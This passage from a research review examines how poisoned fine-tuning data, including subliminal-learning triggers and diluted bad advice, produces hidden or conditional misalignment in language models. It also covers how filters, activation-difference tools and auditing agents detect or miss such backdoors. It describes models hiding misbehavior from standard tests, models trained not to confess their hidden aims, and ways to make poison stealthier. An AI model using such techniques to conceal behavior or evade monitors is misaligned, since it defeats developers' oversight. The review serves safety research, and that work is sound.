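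Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, used the same model and the same number of examples, with wrong answers about code, finance, health and law. Misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and for code it did not appear at all. In their discussion, they warn of dangerous outputs at 10–25%, but their curves for moral alignment don't support that. The models' competence in the subject declined at lower proportions of wrong answers than their alignment did.

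At the other extreme, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that mixing 1% misaligned data into an ordinary fine-tuning set lowered an honesty score by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Differences in the remaining data probably explain part of this spread. In the two GPT-4o studies, the good examples were correct answers to the same kinds of question, so they directly contradicted the bad ones. In the honesty study, they were ordinary task data, which did less to counteract the bad examples. The measures also differ, since a drop in honesty is milder than advice to commit crimes. But the kind of clean data can't explain all of the spread. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that misalignment persisted after unrelated chat data was mixed in, though it fell slightly for some kinds of bad advice. The subject of the advice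 made far more difference than the mixing.

Two further findings cast doubt on any general threshold. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a reported misalignment rate depends on the training data, the model, the training setup, the judge that grades the answers and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Bad examples also differ in their effects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, removing 20% of them could lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones were removed. A percentage measured with randomly chosen examples is therefore a poor guide to what carefully selected ones could do.

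The tests may also miss misalignment that is already there. Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is normally active on the speech of morally dubious characters. It became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. An exploratory experiment with two small Llama models and bad medical advice showed a similar gap. At 5% bad data, the models' internal activations had already moved 28% of the way toward those of a model trained on bad advice alone. Judges who read the answers to ordinary questions noticed almost nothing until all the data was bad. Even with questions optimized to expose the problem, they noticed almost nothing until half of it was. A shift in activations isn't harmful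 in itself, so these results could mean that the models have hidden misalignment or just that they have changed a little.

*Conditional misalignment* supports the first reading, at least for insecure code. The researchers mixed the code with examples of a helpful and harmless assistant. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rates at 20% insecure code were 22.3% and 31.2%. Some misalignment remained at 5% insecure code.

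The share of insecure code also mattered less than one might expect. For GPT-4o, raising it from 20% to 90% increased the misalignment rate under this instruction only from 22.3% to 25.0%. So the clean data had taught the model to confine its misalignment to coding contexts, without removing most of it. This looks like a failed experiment to someone who wants to show that fine-tuning on bad code makes a model broadly malicious, but an attacker might well prefer this result because ordinary safety tests would miss the misalignment.

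The GPT-4o thresholds have another weakness as evidence about attacks. Wang and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both fixed the total at 6,000 examples, so lowering the poison rate also lowered the number of poisoned examples. We therefore cannot tell from their results whether the lower rate or the lower number caused the misalignment to fade.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately, and their result conflicts with the usual view of dilution. Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to it. They told a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists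 and asked it everyday questions.

After training on 5,000 of these poisoned lists alone, the student never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 clean lists, which lowered the poison rate from 100% to just under 5%. The model had written the clean lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. With this mix, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

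Longer training doesn't explain this. A student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the full mixture required, still produced no German. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced a German rate of at most 4.0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the German rate was zero when all or none of them were poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. In a second set of runs, the peak rate was lower and occurred when 35% were poisoned, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

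Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, two things always occur together: the task of continuing a list, and the name Michael. The student can attach the German trait to either. Call the two contributions $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$, and let $\theta$ be the amount of the trait in each poisoned example. Leaving out random noise, training picks the contributions that minimize

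$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The first term is the error on the $n_p$ poisoned examples. The second is the error on the $n_c$ clean examples, which contain the task but neither the name nor the trait. $q$ measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the name. The last two terms are penalties for moving away from the original model. A task shapes the whole prompt while a name is a small detail, so attaching the trait to the task is assumed to carry a much smaller penalty than attaching it to the name, and $a$ is therefore much smaller than $c$.

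With poisoned data alone, the student therefore attaches nearly everything to the task. The test questions are ordinary chat and don't involve number lists, so the trait doesn't show. Clean examples make this solution expensive, because a student that associates number lists with German now makes an error on every clean list. In the formula, they raise the penalty on the task from $a$ to $a + q\,n_c$. Solving for $b_{\text{trig}}$ and dividing by $\theta$ gives the fraction of the trait that the student attaches to the name:

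$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

The authors use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration. With these values, the formula gives:

| Poisoned examples ($n_p$) | Clean examples ($n_c$) | Match ($q$) | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
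| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the last term of the denominator is 1,500/50 = 30, much larger than the other terms. In the third row it is only about 0.015, and $L$ is 0.76, close to its ceiling of $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, or 0.77. More clean data cannot raise $L$ above this ceiling, which depends only on the poison count. The similarity between 0.76 and the measured 72.0% is a coincidence, since the constants were not fitted to the data and $L$ is not a rate of German answers.

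The shape of the formula does match the experiments in several ways. When general instruction data replaced the clean lists, the student produced no German, as the formula predicts for $q = 0$. The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 gave 18.0% German answers by the end of training, and 1,500 gave 70.0%. The number of poisoned examples therefore matters here as well as their rate, and the attacker still has to place several hundred.

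The formula fails in other cases. It implies that poisoned data alone never works, but another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean data. The formula also leaves out batches, the small groups of examples processed in each training step. With 500 poisoned lists, adding clean data weakened the effect again once batches contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the usual training algorithm with a simpler one, Gemma did not learn the German trait at all. They call their mathematical model a simplified hypothesis, which seems right.

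The phenomenon also occurs beyond hidden signals in number lists. After training on 600 examples that paired the name Michael with outdated bird names, Qwen3-8B talked like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names raised this to 71.9%. In a test with a harmful trait, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for a task under a system prompt that asked for this. When trained only on these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same prompt, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When trained on a set of the same size in which only 20% of the examples were poisoned, it gave misaligned answers to 15.7%.

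That last increase is modest, and most of the striking numbers concern harmless traits. Apart from a tiny classifier of handwritten digits, Clarke and colleagues tested only two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on poisoned data they constructed themselves. Nearly all the experiments adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. They did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. They checked the effect of longer training only for the largest mixture of number lists.

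Even so, the finding suggests that a dataset that does nothing at full strength can still do harm in small amounts. A researcher who trains a model on poisoned examples alone and sees no effect could wrongly conclude that they pose no threat. A developer's training set may already contain many clean examples of the same task, which might be what the poisoned examples need to take effect. This matters most for experiments that found little or no effect. The best-known model organisms misbehave plainly when trained on undiluted data, and for them dilution can weaken the effect.

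Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice with no trigger, and 19–25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When they added 30,000 clean examples, the figure fell to 3.4–6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%. The number of poisoned examples was the same, so their share of the data mattered here. They also marked 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with a meaningless tag and mixed them with 30,000 clean, untagged examples. That model gave misaligned answers 39–44% of the time when the tag was present and at most 3.6% of the time when it was absent. Fine-tuning on poisoned data alone would have overstated the danger of the untagged advice in a mixed dataset, though it understated the danger of the number lists.

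## How easily are the poisoned data and the resulting model detected?

A developer can catch poisoning by screening the data before training, or by testing or inspecting the model afterwards. Poisoning that would be caught at one stage may be missed at the other. The number lists that taught a model to answer Michael in German would have looked innocent to any reader. Openly bad data, on the other hand, can produce a model that behaves well in ordinary tests.

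### Screening the data

Most model organisms of emergent misalignment are trained on plainly bad examples. The usual datasets of medical, financial and sports advice contain answers that a careful reader would reject, so a filter could detect them. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, a harmfulness score that needs no access to the model's internals can identify examples that matter for the misalignment. A developer who filtered the data with such a score would probably remove much of what causes the misalignment. Insecure code is harder to recognize, and OpenAI's classifiers did not block it.

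Security researchers have good reason to avoid obviously bad examples, because many filters look for a mismatch between an input and its label. Fendley and colleagues report that such filters do poorly against clean-label attacks. However, these attacks require more poisoned data, about ten times as much for Zeng's attack. Filters for odd wording have done no better. ONION, the defense tested most often in the reviewed papers, looks for words whose removal makes a prompt more fluent, and nearly all the attacks remained effective against it.

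In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the attacker is a vendor who supplies question-and-answer pairs for fine-tuning and wants to bias the model's responses. The biased responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the ordinary ones. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore tend to remove the ordinary responses first.

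Some security papers make no attempt to hide the poisoned data, though. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted text in pretraining data so that a dataset's owner could later check whether someone had trained a model on it. The researchers did not try to make the text look natural, and a standard quality classifier from Nvidia marked every planted document as low quality.

Alignment research also has an exception, in which researchers deliberately made the training data stealthy. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote ten datasets that each teach one kind of misbehavior, such as flattering the user. They kept only examples that showed the misbehavior and that a safety monitor failed to flag. They wanted to know whether an AI system can predict, from the data alone, what fine-tuning will do to a model.

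Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset would significantly increase a certain kind of misbehavior. They scored each forecaster by how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the misbehavior appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked. A more elaborate system reached 0.80. In it, a language model rates how strongly and how broadly the dataset pushes toward misbehavior, and a small statistical model combines the ratings with past results.

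The system's ratings also helped a classifier find bad examples that it and OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. It is less certain that removing flagged examples improves the trained models. Chen and colleagues removed them from 1,000 ordinary chats that had already passed content moderation. Models trained on the remaining chats showed less misalignment in multiple-choice tests than models trained on all 1,000, but the results were mixed when compared with removing the same number of chats at random. The advantage was also unclear in longer conversations.

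This kind of screening is much less promising against a small dose of poisoned data. The system samples 100–200 of the 1,000 examples in a dataset. At the poison rate of Souly's largest model, 0.00016%, only about one in 3,000 random samples of 200 documents would include a poisoned one, if poisoned and clean documents are about equally long. A filter that reads every document avoids this problem and would easily spot gibberish. But Clarke and colleagues warn that judging examples one at a time can underestimate their combined effect, and the data used in phantom transfer also gets past filters.

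### Traces inside the model

The simplest way to inspect a fine-tuned model is to compare its answers with those of the original. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model made this comparison and correctly described a model organism trained on risky financial advice as giving harmful advice. It failed on an organism that silently assumes the user is a woman, which a method that reads only answers can't detect unless the answers show it.

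*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared the models' activations, the numbers they compute internally as they process text. It covered 33 organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become misaligned after training on bad advice, six gave hints about a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

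The researchers ran each organism and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they took the average difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_j(x_i) - h^{\mathrm{base}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a passage, $N$ is 10,000, and $h^{\mathrm{ft}}$ and $h^{\mathrm{base}}$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. The passages have nothing to do with the subject of the fine-tuning, but when the researchers ran the differences through a tool that translates activations into words, 20–80% of the top words were relevant to that subject. They also amplified the differences and added them to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When asked for a clean joke, the organism trained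 on financial advice then recommended high-growth stocks.

To measure how useful this is, they asked an investigating agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each organism had learned:

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Broad objective found | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

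The averages lean heavily on the false-fact organisms. For the six misaligned organisms, the differences alone were reliably enough in only three cases.

The method needs the model's parameters and an earlier, clean version for comparison. A developer who fine-tunes his own model has both. The clean version can be older than the one immediately before the fine-tuning, because the agent did about as well on a set of false-fact organisms when the researchers compared them with the raw pretrained model. But if the poisoned data entered during pretraining, the developer may have no clean version.

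The researchers think that the traces are artificially strong. In a narrow dataset, every example shares a subject, so the model can lower its training error a little by always leaning toward that subject, whatever the input. They tested this explanation by replacing only the part of the activations that lies along $\bar{\delta}$:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\mathrm{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\mathrm{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2}$$

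$P$ picks out the component along $\bar{\delta}$, and $I-P$ keeps everything else. When this component was replaced with the original model's, all three tested models did worse on the fine-tuning data. Two did better on ordinary text, which suggests that the bias toward the fine-tuning subject was a form of overfitting. The result for the third, a Gemma model, was unclear because almost any such replacement disturbed it. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left few or no traces.

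Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces. The false-fact organisms each learned from 40,000 documents, and adding even 4,000 unrelated ones made a clear difference. With 40,000 unrelated documents, the agents no longer reliably found the broad objective. Some models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model.

The method largely failed once half of the training data was unrelated. When an attacker contributes only 1% of someone else's data, the other 99% already dilutes the poison far more than that. The 91% figure therefore shows that typical model organisms are easy to detect with the right tool, but it is weak evidence of how easily a developer would detect an attack.

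### The effect of the training method

Dilution may not be the only factor that affects detection, since researchers can instill the same behavior in many ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two models with about 1 billion parameters each. They used seven training methods and three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever military matters come up. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a more frequent behavior might be easier to find.

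Detectability varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the inspection tool and the underlying model. Quirks trained with one method were fairly consistently hard to detect. Szablewski and colleagues worked the quirk into the developer's original preference-training data, which teaches a model which of two answers is better, and then repeated that stage of training. This method is closer to real data poisoning than the usual practice of fine-tuning a finished model on a separate dataset.

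Distillation also made the quirk harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 more models on the answers of existing model organisms, building each copy on a different underlying model from its teacher's. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, identified the quirk in these copies 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the organisms trained directly. It identified the quirk only 5.6% of the time in copies of organisms made by preference training. The researchers suggest that text written to instill a quirk has an unnatural style that leaves its own traces in the model. A copy learns from answers in which the quirk appears within the teacher's usual writing style.

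Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons using the oracle, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as hard as before in four. This conflicts with the earlier finding on activation differences, which may partly be because mixing also weakened the false beliefs in that study. Some of the fading could therefore have come from weaker learning, whereas Szablewski's team ruled this out by matching the strength of the behavior. The two studies also used partly different tools, so the conflict remains unresolved.

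### Clean results on standard tests

Most developers judge a model mainly by its behavior in tests, and model organisms can be surprisingly hard to catch this way. In *Conditional misalignment*, models trained on mixtures of insecure code and benign chat passed the standard questions but failed the same questions when the prompt also asked for a Python string. The paper reports similar failures after two other common remedies, and with a dataset that had seemed safe.

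One remedy is to train the model on good examples afterwards. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did about as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. When the questions also requested a Python string, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate without the request. That rate is still too low to satisfy most attackers.

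In the dataset that had seemed safe, users ask for insecure code for legitimate reasons, such as a class. GPT-4.1 trained on this data did well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions included a note that the answer was for a class and served a legitimate purpose, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

The other remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the bad behavior expected, such as telling the model that it is a malicious assistant. This is meant to make the model behave well when the instruction is absent. Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude. The researchers tried it on a dataset of 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, models called themselves Hitler in 31% of their answers when a question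 asked for that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time when the instruction was absent, but the rate was close to 100% when it was restored. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, though that share varied widely between models.

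Two changes to the training data reduced the misalignment. When GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, restoring the prompt made 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned if another model had written the false answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced it. Both changes make the experiment more like the reinforcement learning that companies use, so the higher rates may overstate the risk there. However, the paper also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that in a realistic reinforcement learning setup, safety training removed the misalignment from chat tests but left up to 70% of it in tests where the model acted as an agent.

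The researchers suggest that a model can fit bad training data either by changing its behavior everywhere or by tying the bad behavior to features of the context. Remedies mainly affect the general change. Clarke's formula is based on similar reasoning.

The misbehavior in these experiments was hidden as a side effect of measures a careful developer might take, so a method can be stealthy even if its builders didn't intend it to be. Finding the misbehavior requires a cue related to the bad data. A researcher who built the dataset can guess the cue, and so can an attacker who planted it, but a developer who doesn't know about the bad data probably can't.

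### When realism and stealth coincide

Researchers also build organisms to test auditors, the people, AI agents and tools that look for hidden problems in a model. An organism that is too easy to detect is a poor test. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* therefore recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while keeping the intended behavior, and Szablewski and colleagues recommend including distilled organisms as hard test cases. An attacker might follow the same advice to hide a behavior.

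The overlap is clearest in *AuditBench* (2026), for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. At first the models often admitted to their behavior when asked. The researchers considered this unrealistic because a capable misaligned model might conceal its aims, so they collected the confessions and trained the models not to make them.

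An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then had ten guesses at each model's behavior. Averaged over the tools it tried, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. The easiest models had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and the researchers had trained them only to imitate answers without confessions. The hardest had learned from example conversations, followed by training that also penalized confessions. With the hardest group, the agent did worse using nine of the twelve tools than it did using ordinary chat. To build a more demanding benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues improved what Fendley and colleagues call model stealth. They also released the models and the training data.

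This weakens the premise that alignment researchers rarely optimize for properties an attacker needs. How much it helps an attacker depends on what he controls. Training a model against its own confessions requires control of the training, so an attacker who releases his own backdoored model can do it, but one who slips documents into another company's dataset can't. Mixing in unrelated data gives the second attacker nothing new, because the developer's data already dilutes the poison. Advising researchers to do the same only brings their model organisms closer to the conditions of a real attack.

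Distillation is a harder case for the claim because it works through data alone. A vendor could in principle supply answers written by a compromised model, and the resulting behavior might be harder to find than behavior trained in with purpose-written examples. Szablewski's experiments are only weak evidence that this would work in practice. They used very small models and harmless quirks, and the copies learned mostly or entirely from the organisms' answers. The team also found that its rankings of training methods often did not hold from one model to another, so an attacker would have trouble predicting what will stay hidden.

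Realism and stealth can also conflict. In their study of how to train organisms, Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. Their medical organisms already had almost no readable traces in their activations, and adding chat data made their written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. After training on one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model, a difference that a developer could notice by comparing the two.

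More natural organisms were sometimes easier to inspect. Among 19 organisms from the *Lottery* project, the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's intermediate activations as words, revealed quirks more readily in those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge. Among the medical organisms, those with a racial bias revealed more about it if they had stayed medically competent, while those with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept their chat quality. These are correlations, but they suggest that making an organism more like a normal model doesn't necessarily make its hidden behavior harder to find.

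The two aims also call for different amounts of model stealth. A researcher who wants a realistic organism should stop making it stealthier once it is about as hard to detect as a model that became misaligned naturally, although nobody knows how hard that is. An attacker has no reason to stop there. A researcher who builds one of Ward's worst-case organisms doesn't either, so in that kind of work the two aims call for largely the same stealth.

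The distinction between demonstrating misalignment and engineering an attack is clearer for the other requirements, that the poisoned data look innocent and make up only a small part of someone else's training set. AuditBench instilled behaviors using either 6,000 conversations, half of which openly demonstrated them, or 40,000 documents describing them. This data didn't have to meet either requirement.

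## How precisely can the builder choose what the model does?

An attacker with a definite goal needs control over which behavior the model learns, how often the behavior appears, and on which inputs. Let $B$ be the behavior he wants and $T$ the set of inputs on which he wants it. Two probabilities describe most of his control:

$$h = P(B \mid x\in T), \qquad f = P(B \mid x\notin T)$$

Here $h$ is the attack success rate and $f$ is the rate of false activations. The builder usually wants $h$ close to 1 and $f$ close to 0. He also has to get $B$ right, because a model can change its behavior on exactly the intended inputs and still do something he didn't want.

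Emergent misalignment gives the builder little control over exactly what the model does. He chooses the training data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, but the model also misbehaves in ways that weren't in the data, which is part of why the result is scientifically striking. Suppose an attacker wants a model to promote one company's shares. If fine-tuning makes 30% of its answers misaligned, and one misaligned answer in 50 happens to promote those shares, then 0.6% of all its answers do what he wants. Another 29.4% are misaligned in ways that don't help him and may expose the attack. Broad misbehavior would suit an attacker with a vaguer goal, such as embarrassing the developer, because almost any bad answer would serve it.

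### Optimizing for the researcher

Rare misbehavior is a nuisance for researchers too. The Nature referee had pointed to the low rates. The worst of the original open-weight models, a coding version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters, gave incoherent answers 33% of the time, much more often than it gave misaligned ones. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) replaced the insecure code with bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice, given in reply to innocent questions. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

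| Model | Training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Coder-32B | Insecure code (the original organism) | 6% |
| Qwen-32B | Bad advice | 18–39% |
| Qwen-14B | Bad advice, all parameters trained | up to 36% |
| Qwen-14B | Bad advice, minimal adapter | 9.5% (sports), 16% (medicine), 21.5% (finance) |
| Gemma-3-12B | Bad advice, all parameters trained, three passes through the data | about 10% |
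| Llama-1B | Bad advice | up to 9% |

With the new data, fewer than 1% of Qwen-32B's answers were incoherent. Every dataset misaligned all nine models the team tried, including one with only 0.5 billion parameters, though Gemma models were harder to misalign.

An adapter is a small set of added parameters that researchers train while leaving the original ones unchanged. The minimal version changes a single weight matrix $W$ in one of the model's 48 layers:

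$$W' = W + s\,b\,a^{\top}$$

For an input $x$ to the weight matrix it modifies, the adapter adds $s\,(a^{\top}x)\,b$ to the output, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors and $s$ is a constant. The addition is always along the direction $b$, and only the amount varies. This makes it much easier to study what misalignment looks like inside a model. An attacker who only contributes data can't use this method, because the developer decides which parameters to train.

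Turner's team also checked that the misalignment was broad. They wanted a model trained on reckless sports advice to be misaligned on other subjects too, and reported that 90% of its misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport. A targeted attacker would want the misalignment to be narrow. The team concedes that the usual score doesn't measure breadth directly, and suggests measuring separately how far the answers depart from honesty, goodwill and social norms.

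More recent organisms of this type behave similarly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% for medicine, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports, on 168 prompts outside the training subjects. So even organisms that researchers chose for their strong effect answer most questions acceptably.

### Where the misbehavior spreads

The builder has little control over which questions trigger the misbehavior. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. They could use the activations that particular questions produced in the model before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. An attacker with a copy of the original model could perhaps make the same predictions, but that wouldn't let them choose which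 questions trigger the misbehavior.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) goes further and gives a rule for how much a trained persona spreads. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be how often the model shows the persona in the subject it was trained on, and $p_{\text{out}}$ how often it does so in another subject. For a given pair of subjects, models and training settings fall near one line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

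$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. With made-up values of $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=1$, a persona that appears 50% of the time in its own subject appears 16% of the time in the other. If it appears 84% of the time in its own subject, it appears 50% of the time in the other. An attacker who wants reliable misbehavior in one subject would therefore get a lot of it in others, where he doesn't want it.

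The slope $\beta$ can be changed, but mainly by someone who runs the training. It was generally lower when the researchers trained only the deeper layers of a model. Training only the early layers could make the persona spread more than training the whole model did.

Builders who fully control the training can sometimes choose a model's behavior very precisely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that produces sexist but not racist content, and does so when a prompt expresses a fervent love of Harry Potter but not when it just mentions the books. The researchers trained each of their models until the behavior was reliable, whereas an outsider gets one attempt and the developer decides how long the training lasts.

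The builder may not have full control, though. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), how far a behavior spreads beyond its training context varies. OpenAI has reported that a quirk it trained into one persona surfaced throughout a deployed model. Small features of the data can also matter more than the builder realizes. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this effect turned out to depend largely on the length of the responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the meaning, they could again push models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior.

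### Attacks with a chosen target

Li and colleagues surveyed fine-tuning security and tested published attacks. They poisoned a standard set of 52,000 instructions and used it to fine-tune three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. One attack, Virtual Prompt Injection, changes how a model responds to a chosen topic. Another, AutoPoison, has no trigger and is meant to affect answers on any topic.

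| Attack and aim | Poison rate | Result on the intended inputs | Result on comparable other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Prompt Injection: negative answers about Joe Biden | 1% | 0% negative, 69.5–71.5% positive | 0–0.5% positive |
| Virtual Prompt Injection: a harmless line of code in answers about Python | 1% | 64.5–71.5% | 1.0–1.5% |
| AutoPoison: mention McDonald's | 10% | 4.0–7.4% | – |
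| AutoPoison: refuse ordinary requests | 10% | 24.4–27.0% | – |

Li and colleagues summarize the topic-triggered results as 64–72% success, but only the code attack worked as designed. The Biden attack changed the model's tone only on the intended topic, but it made the model praise him instead of criticizing him, so its success rate was zero by the definition above. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1, which wrote their poisoned examples, may have slanted them differently from the examples in the original study, where 44.5% of answers about Biden were negative. GPT-5.1 also graded the answers and may have judged sentiment differently. Either way, the tests show good control over the inputs and the frequency, but not over the behavior itself.

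The comparison with AutoPoison is also less direct than it looks. Li and colleagues conclude that steering with a trigger is more effective than inserting content everywhere, but the attacks differ in their aims and poison rates as well as in the trigger. Their success rates also cover different inputs. If 2% of the questions users ask a model are about Python, an attack that works on 70% of those questions affects 1.4% of all answers. AutoPoison got its brand name into 4.0–7.4% of answers to a random selection of instructions, so an advertiser might well prefer it. The two AutoPoison rows allow a fair comparison because the poison rate and training were the same. The models learned to refuse requests much more readily than to mention McDonald's.

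None of these percentages can be compared with a misalignment rate. A success rate of 70% for the code attack means that one particular line appeared in 70% of answers about one topic. A misalignment rate of 40% means that a judge gave a low enough score to 40% of answers to a few open-ended questions, whatever was wrong with them. Those answers may have nothing in common that an attacker could use. The share of training data that was poisoned also differs, at 1% in one case and all of it in the other. The higher percentage therefore doesn't mean that the code attack is nearly twice as strong, or a better way to make a model generally malicious.

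Triggered attacks sometimes fired without the trigger. Li and colleagues also tested BadAgent, which teaches an agent to run a malicious command after a trigger phrase. With half the training examples poisoned, the attack succeeded every time in all five models they tried, but the command also appeared on 5% of clean inputs in the smallest model and on 70–100% in the others. Lowering the poison rate to 16.6% reduced these false activations to between 0% and 35%, but success then ranged from 90% in the smallest model to zero in another. An attacker who didn't know which model the developer would use could hardly have chosen the right poison rate.

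### Conditions that the data only imply

In the demonstrations so far, the training data openly showed the behavior the builder wanted. Some recent ones leave the model to infer much of it. Betley and colleagues introduced "inductive backdoors" in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). One of their datasets contains 90 answers about Hitler, which *Conditional misalignment* reused to test inoculation. A typical example gives Wagner as a favorite composer, which is harmless in itself. From such details, GPT-4.1 learned to take on Hitler's whole persona when a prompt asked for the unusual format of the training examples. Otherwise, it still identified as ChatGPT.

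The builder of such a dataset has considerable control over the inputs and some over the behavior, since he picks the persona. But the model has to infer what that persona would say. Even in the special format, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler less than a third of the time and gave misaligned answers to only 11% of general questions. How often the behavior appears can also depend on chance. After training with the inoculation prompt, models that differed only in their random seed called themselves Hitler from 0% to 90% of the time when told "When roleplaying, be funny!"

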